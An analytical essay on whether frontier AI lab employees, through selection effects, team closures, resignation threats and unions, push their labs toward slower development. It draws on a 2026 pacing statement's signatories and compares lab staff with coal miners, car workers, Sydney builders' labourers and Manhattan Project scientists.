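Openings are an imperfect guide to who works at a company. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. Categories also differ between counts. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology jobs, classed 36% of Anthropic's 406 openings as software engineering, only 12% as sales and only 6% as research. The sales figure may be low because TrueUp possibly counts customer-facing engineers under engineering. On either count, researchers will become a smaller share of Anthropic's staff if the company hires roughly in line with its advertisements.

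People who work on safety are a small minority. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety there, which is around 2% of the staff. His count was generous because it included people who build guardrails, test models, write the rules for how models should behave and carry out investigations, as well as those who study how to keep advanced AI under control.

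Nobody has published what sales staff think about the pace of AI development. They have an obvious reason to want new models, which are easier to sell than old ones. But they could keep selling a good current model during a pause, and a scandal over a dangerous release would make their job much harder. So new account managers won't necessarily all favour speed.

### How a lab can change its mind when no employee does

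A selection effect is a change in what a group wants caused by people joining or leaving. Suppose a lab called Cedar has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom want slower development, and a lab called Elm has 200, 100 of whom want the same. Sixty of Cedar's 300 move to Elm. Cedar then hires 4,000 people, 400 of whom want slower development.

| | Cautious share at Cedar | Cautious share at Elm | Cautious share at both labs together |
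|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 50% | 33% |
| After 60 people move | 26% | 62% | 33% |
| After Cedar hires 4,000 | 13% | 62% | 15% |

The move makes Elm more cautious and Cedar less so, although none of the 1,200 people has changed what they want. The hiring then affects Cedar much more than the departures did. Cedar ends up with 640 cautious employees, more than twice as many as it started with, but their share of the staff falls from almost a third to about an eighth.

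Anthropic began with a move of this kind. According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and Daniela Amodei its vice president of safety and policy before they founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. The investment firm InterCapital says they left over OpenAI's direction on safety. They probably had several reasons, but whatever those were, OpenAI lost the executive in charge of safety policy and several senior researchers with similar concerns. Like-minded people could now go to Anthropic.

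More people left in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August (Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*). The article names ten people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. At least five of the ten signed the July 2026 statement on pacing: Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov as employees of Anthropic, and John Schulman as chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

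Those four are a tiny fraction of the 533 Anthropic employees who signed on the first day, so they explain almost none of the gap between Anthropic's signing rate and OpenAI's. If selection explains the gap, it must have happened mostly when thousands of people first applied and chose one company over the other. Some people have also moved the other way. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had previously worked at Anthropic.

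Kokotajlo suspected that most of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, though he couldn't speak for all of them. He also told Goldman that the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that people were "individually giving up". OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

Leaving one at a time greatly reduced the specialists' leverage. If fourteen of them had threatened to leave together, OpenAI would have faced losing almost half its long-term safety researchers at once. Instead, managers could absorb each loss separately, and anyone who stayed and wanted to object had fewer allies every month.

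Those who stay may also change their minds. Kokotajlo warned that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends partly on what the majority thinks and partly on people's incentives. An engineer who hears colleagues worry every week about losing control of AI may take the danger seriously, but may gradually stop after those colleagues leave. If so, the first departures change a lab's direction more than the table's arithmetic implies.

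### When a safety team closes

OpenAI has closed at least three teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI. It disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024 and Rosie Campbell's AGI readiness team later that year. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the closure of a third, a group of seven that promoted the company's mission and that Achiam had led since September 2024. OpenAI transferred the seven to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist.

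When a lab closes a safety team, the team's members may stay at the company, so the headcount of cautious employees may not fall at all. Kolter told the court that other teams had taken over some of the superalignment and AGI readiness research, and Kokotajlo said in 2024 that some of the superalignment researchers who stayed were doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

But acting together becomes harder for them. A team has a manager who can speak for it, a regular meeting and a shared sense of what would be going too far. Seven people scattered among 10,000 have none of these. According to NeuronFeed, Campbell testified that when she joined it was "common for people to talk about AGI and safety issues". Such conversations would probably become rarer at any company that grew so fast.

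Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on AGI safety, while Kolter used a much broader definition, so their figures of 16 and 200 do not show that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold. Shares of total staff are a little more useful. Kokotajlo's original 30 were about 4% of the 770 people at OpenAI in November 2023, while Kolter's 200 are about 2% of the current staff. Since even the broader count gives a smaller share, the people whose job is to think about catastrophe almost certainly make up a smaller part of the company than they did in 2023.

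### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

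The researchers give a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, though he considered that communication his job.

Wang said OpenAI told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the executive had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. They also say that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still check what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details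 before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. The three write that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so a researcher might have broken a rule, or come close to breaking one, while trying to do the job well. Outsiders can't settle the matter until OpenAI says which rules it means. All three had signed the July statement, but so had Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, and Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. The dispute was therefore not simply between people who favour pacing and people who don't.

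Three people are 1.5% of OpenAI's safety staff, so their departure barely changes what the workforce wants. It may have a much larger effect on what the others are willing to say. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak and unsure what is now permitted. Its signatories have an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is plausible. An employee who doesn't know exactly what led to a dismissal will avoid anything that looks similar, including conversations with outside evaluators that OpenAI would have allowed.

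Employees who believe the company's account have less reason to keep quiet, since on that account only people who mishandle information are at risk. The dismissals might also provoke more organising. Wang told the remaining employees that unless they "take a stand now", she feared the three would not be the last. Dismissals can frighten some people into silence and make others angry enough to sign something, and it will be hard to tell from outside which group is larger.

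### Which jobs the July signatories do

The July 2026 list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* is the best public evidence of how concern about pace varies by job. The launch-day copy had 867 named signatories. About 40 of them listed a job title in safety, alignment or a related field, and about nine listed one in sales.

At OpenAI, at least 18 of the 330 signatories had safety, alignment or preparedness in their titles. That is about 5% of the company's signatories, compared with 2% of its staff. At least 9% of Kolter's 200 therefore signed, about three times the rate for the company as a whole. Kolter may not have counted two of the 18, a recruiter and a trust-and-safety analyst, but leaving them out lowers the rate only to 8%.

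The true rate must be higher, because many people who work on safety did not give such a title. Korbak and Balesni signed as "member of technical staff", and Wang gave only her employer. The 267 anonymous signatories can't reverse the finding, since those from OpenAI are already counted in the 330, and any of them who work on safety would make the over-representation greater.

The evidence about sales is weaker. Three of OpenAI's signatories gave sales titles and another four said they helped customers deploy AI. These seven make up 2% of the company's signatories, although such roles made up 28% of its openings in March. But a salesperson who worried about annoying a manager could have signed anonymously or left out their title. If all 267 anonymous signatories worked in sales, which is very unlikely, salespeople would account for 24% of the whole list. It is also quite possible that most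 sales staff never saw the statement, because the organisers would naturally have started with researchers they knew.

Safety staff have a practical reason to want more time, apart from any stronger fear of disaster. The faster a lab releases models, the less safety work they can finish. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team that works on overseeing advanced models, wanted the option to buy time so his field could catch up.

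Job titles are still only a rough guide to opinion. One of the most alarmed comments came from Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, who called building uncontrolled superhuman AI "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Pretraining staff build the models that a slowdown would delay, yet Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, signed because a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Six of OpenAI's signatories also mentioned pretraining in their titles.

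Selection may also explain a change at Meta. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and Time noted that no Meta employees had signed it. 62 Meta employees signed the July 2026 statement, and at least 13 of them gave titles in AI safety, security or integrity. Meta may have hired people who were already worried, or its existing staff may have become worried as the models improved. The two statements also asked for different things, which may account for some of the change. Comparing when the 62 joined Meta would help, because if most of them arrived after 2023, selection would be the likelier explanation.

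### Surveys of researchers

The 2022 AI Impacts survey covered machine learning researchers' views on danger, but not on pace. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for labs to halt work together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey that included questions closer to the issue of pace. Of 51 experts, 98% agreed that labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

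In one respect the survey statement is a stronger demand than the July statement, since the experts agreed that labs should pause, not just that governments should prepare for a pause. But each expert could decide what "sufficiently dangerous" meant. Goldman reported that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three prominent AI researchers, thought in 2024 that AGI was decades away and the fear of it overhyped. Someone with that opinion could agree with the survey statement without ever expecting it to slow any lab down.

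Neither survey was designed to measure the views of frontier lab staff, who could be more or less cautious than other researchers because of who chooses to work at the labs. People who think nobody should build advanced AI rarely apply to a company that builds it, which would make lab staff less cautious than the field as a whole. But some people join a lab because they expect AI to be dangerous, and researchers who find talk of extinction silly may prefer to work elsewhere.

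A survey of researchers also leaves out most of the labs' current employees, so we could learn little from even a perfect one about how OpenAI's engineers, account managers and recruiters would vote. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which changed some people's minds.

### A vote that fails and a threat that succeeds

Suppose the 10,000 employees of a lab vote on whether to delay its next model by four months for safety testing, although no rival will delay theirs. The staff numbers and levels of support are invented, except that safety staff are 2% of the total, as at OpenAI.

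| Group | Employees | Support for the delay | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Research | 1,300 | 50% | 650 |
| Product and engineering | 5,000 | 25% | 1,250 |
| Sales and support | 3,500 | 10% | 350 |
| All staff | 10,000 | 24% | 2,410 |

The delay loses by more than three to one. If only safety and research staff could vote, it would pass with 810 votes out of 1,500, or 54%. The outcome depends on who can vote. This matters for DeepMind's union ballot, which covers about 1,200 people in London and not all of Google. It may also matter for the special employee stock that Anthropic described in its share-offering documents. If each employee's vote carries the same weight on the limited matters the stock covers, a salesperson who joined last month would have as much say on them as the head of pretraining.

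A threat to leave works differently, because its force depends on how much damage the people making it could do. Suppose that 120 of the 1,300 researchers are training the next model, and that 70 of them want the delay and 50 oppose it. Suppose also that every ten who leave set the model back by a month, and that the managers believe any threat they hear and care only about finishing the model as soon as possible.

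| Who threatens to leave | Setback if managers refuse the delay | Setback if managers agree to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 4 months |
| The 70 who want the delay | 7 months | 4 months |
| The 50 who oppose the delay | None | 9 months |
| Both groups | 7 months | 9 months |

If only the 70 organise, the managers agree to the delay, because refusing would set them back seven months and agreeing sets them back four. Those 70 people, 0.7% of the workforce, win something that three quarters of their colleagues voted against. If the 50 organise as well, the managers refuse, because agreeing would now set them back another five months through lost researchers, nine in total. The outcome changes because the people who oppose the delay have organised too, not because anyone has changed their opinion.

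When both groups carry out their threats, the 70 cautious researchers leave and the model arrives seven months late. That is longer than the delay they asked for, but the company does not spend the time on safety testing. The team that finishes the model consists entirely of people who opposed the delay, so nobody on it will threaten to leave over safety the next time a similar question comes up.

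The threat also works only if enough researchers join it. Losing 40 would set the model back four months, the same as accepting the delay, so the cautious group needs more than 40 people, or about a third of the team. If AI tools made researchers easier to replace, so that every ten departures set the model back only a week, losing all 120 would delay it by only 12 weeks. The managers could then refuse and still finish sooner than if they had agreed.

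Real managers care about more than the finishing date. They might give in to 30 people if one of them was irreplaceable, or refuse 100 to avoid encouraging more threats. Other groups have leverage too. If the 3,500 sales and support staff walked out, revenue would fall immediately, though the next model would still be finished on time.

The 200 safety staff may be able to slow a release without winning a vote or threatening to resign. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Such a committee needs people to test the models and explain the results, so a few dozen safety researchers can influence its decisions if it trusts their findings.

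The events of November 2023 also began with a small group. Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers resigned in support of Altman on the first night, before any staff letter. Pachocki is now OpenAI's chief scientist and has warned against continuing to scale at full speed for much longer. If he and the people who train OpenAI's models threatened to leave over the release of a model they thought unsafe, managers would have to take them seriously, even if most of the other 10,000 employees wanted it released.

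## Which way have organised workers pushed in other dangerous industries?

Workers in other dangerous industries have acted together for much longer than lab employees, who have done so for less than a decade. In the forum debate *Unions for AI safety?*, some people expected a union to slow dangerous work, while others thought workers mostly act on dangers to themselves. American coal miners are a good test of both views because one union has dealt with both underground accidents, which kill its own members, and carbon dioxide from burning coal, which mostly harms outsiders.

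### Coal miners and accidents underground

The United Mine Workers of America (UMWA) has demanded safer mines since 1890. By the 1980s, its safety committees at individual mines carried out their own inspections, accompanied government inspectors and, in extreme cases, could shut down a hazardous section.

Researchers found it surprisingly hard to show that any of this helped. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no benefit, and several found more injuries at union mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, suspected that union and non-union mines reported injuries differently. Miners without a union may not report a bad back because they fear their employer, but a death is hard to hide at either kind of mine.

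Morantz therefore compared injuries that are easy to hide with injuries that are not. The sample covered 2,645 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, of which 356 had a union for at least part of that time. The estimates below are for injuries per hour worked, adjusted for factors including each mine's size, age, productivity, and earlier injuries and penalties.

| Injury | Union mines compared with non-union mines |
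|---|---|
| Non-traumatic, such as repetitive strain | 35% more |
| All injuries | 15% more |
| Traumatic, such as fractures and amputations | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | 65% fewer |

Union mines look safer than non-union mines, especially when the comparison uses injuries that are harder to hide. The estimated reduction in deaths is imprecise, with a likely range of 29% to 83%, because only 353 miners in the sample died.

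Union mines may also have differed in ways that Morantz could not measure, such as their miners' experience. Among the 164 mines that gained or lost a union during the period, traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower with a union, a difference that could be due to chance. Deaths were still 62% lower. Morantz considers those mines a poor guide because more than half went through a major disruption, such as a change of owner, at about the time they gained or lost the union.

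This is still fairly good evidence that a union can make employers more careful. The non-union mines provide an estimate of the baseline, which most of the lab cases lack. But the benefit was slow to appear. Traumatic injuries were only slightly lower at union mines before 1999, and more than 30% lower afterwards. A union official told Morantz that it can take a generation to establish a strong safety culture. If lab staff have only a few years of bargaining power left, they can't wait that long.

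Most studies of other industries, however, including construction and manufacturing, have found no clear reduction in accidents where workers had a union.

### Coal miners and the climate

In 2014 the same union bused miners to Washington to protest against the government's Clean Power Plan, which would limit greenhouse gases from power plants. The government expected the plan to cut these emissions to 30% below their 2005 level by 2030. "We are fighting for our livelihood," one of the union's vice presidents told the crowd, according to HuffPost. Unions of electrical workers, boilermakers and utility workers also saw the plan as a threat to jobs. ISHN's *Coal miners rally against EPA's Clean Power Plan* calls their position an "unusual alliance" with the coal industry.

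The United Mine Workers of America (UMWA) went to court over greenhouse-gas standards in 2015 (Climate Litigation Database, *United Mine Workers of America, AFL-CIO v. EPA*, 2015). When the Trump administration withdrew the Clean Power Plan, the UMWA supported the withdrawal but asked for "a more reasonable replacement rule".

The union did support a 2009 climate bill, its president, Cecil Roberts, said in Eos' *Union leader talks coal and climate*. The bill would have invested heavily in removing carbon dioxide from the smoke of coal plants. If that technology worked, miners could keep their jobs while emissions fell.

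So the union fought for limits that protected miners and against limits that mostly protected other people. But a stronger mine roof costs the owner money and usually leaves the miner with a job, while a strict carbon limit may close the mine. The miners may have cared about outsiders but been unwilling to lose their jobs for them.

### Car workers and fuel economy

The United Auto Workers (UAW) took a similar position on fuel-economy rules, which reduce pollution and oil use but make cars more expensive to develop. The union said in its *Energy Issues* that it had supported the federal programme since it began in 1975 but could not accept "excessive increases" that would put members' jobs at risk. When members of Congress proposed a standard of 35 miles per gallon by 2018, the union called it an "extreme, dangerous proposal", according to WardsAuto's *UAW Makes Pitch for Hill-Terry CAFE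 Proposal*.

The union also worried about how the cost would be divided among companies. In testimony to the Senate, the UAW cited an estimate that one proposal would cost carmakers $114 billion in retooling. General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler, which employed most of the union's carmaking members, would pay about three quarters of that. Staff at an AI lab might similarly object to a coordinated slowdown if they expected it to set their lab back more than its rivals.

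The Detroit Bureau reported that the union changed its position in 2009 under pressure from the Obama administration, which was then bailing out General Motors and Chrysler. The union later chose to join environmental groups in supporting higher standards. Ten years later, when the government proposed freezing the standards, the union and the carmakers again agreed, this time that a freeze would bring "protracted litigation and uncertainty", according to The Truth About Cars' *Gas War Watch* (2019).

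In most of these disputes, the miners and car workers were helping their employers resist a government, not asking them to be less careful than they had planned. The equivalent at a frontier lab would be a union that lobbied alongside managers against a law to limit the lab's pace, but never argued with them about pace itself. Two American unions are too few to show how common such alliances are, but they show that organised workers don't always favour restraint.

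### The Sydney green bans

Builders' labourers in Sydney went much further on behalf of outsiders. Between 1971 and 1975 they refused to work on more than 40 projects that they thought would harm the city. Hogg's *Green Bans Forever* values the halted development at 3 billion Australian dollars, while Burgmann and Burgmann's *Much more than green bans* (2011) values it at 5 billion.

The first ban protected Kelly's Bush, harbourside bushland where a developer planned to build luxury houses. Thirteen local women had failed to persuade the local and state governments to save it, so they turned to the New South Wales Builders Labourers' Federation. The union would not act without local support, according to the National Museum of Australia's *First green bans*. The women called a public meeting, more than 600 people came, and the union imposed the ban in June 1971.

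Some of these bans protected people much like the labourers themselves, such as tenants in working-class suburbs whose homes developers wanted to demolish. But the union also intervened in a dispute in which few of its members can have had a personal stake. In June 1973 it stopped construction at Macquarie University because a college there had expelled a student for being gay, and it lifted the ban after the university's council ordered his reinstatement.

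Jack Mundey, the union's best-known leader, wrote to a newspaper that its members wanted to build, but preferred hospitals, schools and good housing to office blocks. Sydney was in the middle of a construction boom, so a labourer who turned down one site could probably find work on another. The bans therefore threatened members' livelihoods much less than a carbon limit threatens a miner's, which suggests that workers will act for outsiders when they have little to lose.

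Developers also found it hard to get around a ban, because it applied to the site, whichever company had the contract, and most of the city's building labourers belonged to the union. The engine drivers' union, whose members controlled the bulldozers, joined in. A builder who respected a ban did not have to fear that a rival would take over the job, so the bans worked like a coordinated slowdown.

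The union's leaders mattered too. In May 1970 they had adopted the principle that workers could insist that their labour not be used in harmful ways. Mundey and about a hundred of the most committed activists were Communists, according to The Greens' *Green Bans*, but the union had about 11,000 members. The leaders had won large pay rises for the members, earned the same wage as them, and had to go back to labouring after at most six years in office.

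In September 1973, 800 labourers voted to continue working with residents and to demand more control over what they built. Hogg takes this as evidence that members supported their leaders. It is some evidence, but the 800 were only about 7% of the membership, so we are as uncertain about most members' views as we are about those of most lab employees.

Employers tried to end the bans that year by locking the labourers out of building sites. A judge rejected the lockout, ruling that green bans were not about relations between employers and employees. Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning to argue that a union could not bargain over the company's contracts. But the Sydney labourers did not need a right to bargain over the bans as long as they could refuse the work.

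Other unions did the branch more damage. Another building union condemned the labourers' "go it alone" attitude, and their own national federation threatened to intervene. According to the IWW, a radical union, the federation's leaders under Norm Gallagher then removed the Sydney leadership for going beyond normal union business, and developers and conservative politicians approved. Burgmann (2022) dates the end of the branch to 24 March 1975 and says it could not survive without the support of the other building unions. Some of its gains lasted. Kelly's Bush is now a permanent public reserve, and governments improved their planning laws.

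### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project scientists resemble AI lab researchers more closely than builders do. They were highly skilled, and many believed they had to build a terrible weapon before someone worse did. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote that fear of a German bomb had been the main reason American scientists started the work (Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*).

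The history of the atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that lab staff would stop racing once their rivals did. According to CERN Courier, few of the scientists assembling the weapons at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue even as Germany's defeat approached, although they knew Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Their fear of Germany may still have been sincere, because the war with Japan gave them another reason to continue.

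Scientists at a Chicago laboratory also objected. On 1 June 1945 a government committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton briefed the laboratory the next day, and seven scientists led by James Franck replied on 11 June.

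Franck and colleagues argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and start an arms race. They expected other countries to catch up within 8 to 10 years. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. They thought that even if no agreement was possible, the United States should keep the bomb secret for longer, because rivals unsure that it worked would start more slowly. They did not rule out using it on Japan later. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the government's scientific advisers disagreed, because they thought no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender.

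One of the seven, Leo Szilard, also organised a petition. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked President Truman to rule out using the bomb at that stage of the war, and 59 people signed it. To attract more support, Szilard wrote a milder version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed this version, including Szilard, only 11 more than signed the first.

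Truman never saw the petition. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not pass it to the Secretary of War's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Someone later sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials wanted these lists so they could retaliate.

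### What the Chicago scientists voted for

The same laboratory held a secret ballot that July. Gizmodo reports that about 250 scientists received the question. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes.

| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to end the war quickly with few American losses | 23 | 15% |
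| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Three of the five options allowed full use of the bomb, and 131 people (87%) chose one of them. The other 19 wanted to rule that out for the rest of the war. Yet 127 people (85%) chose something milder than using the bomb in the most effective way, so both sides could claim a large majority.

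The most popular option was also the vaguest, since a "military demonstration in Japan" might mean bombing an empty island, a naval base or a city. This makes the result hard to interpret, even though the ballot was secret.

The scientists also organised late. Szilard dated the final petition 17 July, the day after the first successful test and less than three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. They had the most power while the project still needed them to produce the bomb, but few wanted to stop then. By July 1945 the army could use the weapon without their help, and neither Franck's committee nor the petition's signatories threatened to stop work. Lab staff who wait for unmistakable evidence of danger could also organise too late, particularly if AI can do their jobs by then.

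### Where lab employees fit

Like miners, lab employees would be among the victims of a catastrophe in their industry. In Morantz's data, the average non-union mine had about 11 deaths a year per 10,000 full-time workers. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, or about 1% a year. An employee who agrees with him would put their own yearly risk of death from AI at roughly nine times that of the average non-union miner, and so has an even stronger personal reason to demand safety.

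But a miner can remove much of that danger by making one mine safer, whatever happens at other mines. A unilateral slowdown is more like closing one coal mine to protect the climate, because the staff would make much of the sacrifice while other labs carried on. A coordinated slowdown is closer to the federal mine safety law of 1969, which covered every coal mine in the country. Organised labour did much to get that law passed, so workers have demanded rules for a whole industry before, when their own lives were at stake.

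Miners also knew which dangers to fear. Union leaders told Morantz that young recruits who had not grown up in mining towns, with their memories of explosions and collapses, showed little interest in safety. Most lab employees are recent recruits too, and no AI disaster has yet killed their colleagues, so they may be in as much danger as miners without being as afraid.

Another difference is that miners and car workers feared for their jobs, whereas a researcher who leaves a frontier lab can usually find another well-paid job. That should make researchers less defensive about their industry, but their equity ties them to their company's success more directly than a wage ties a miner to a mine.

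Researchers can change jobs easily, which gives them some of the Sydney labourers' freedom, but moving doesn't have the same effect. A labourer who refused to build an office block could go and build a hospital, and the office block stayed unbuilt. A researcher who leaves one frontier lab for another will probably help to train a rival's model. To copy the green bans, researchers would have to refuse a particular kind of work, such as automating AI research without outside supervision, at every leading lab. The Sydney union could impose its bans because it covered most of the labourers in one city, while the proposed DeepMind union would cover only some of the staff at one company.
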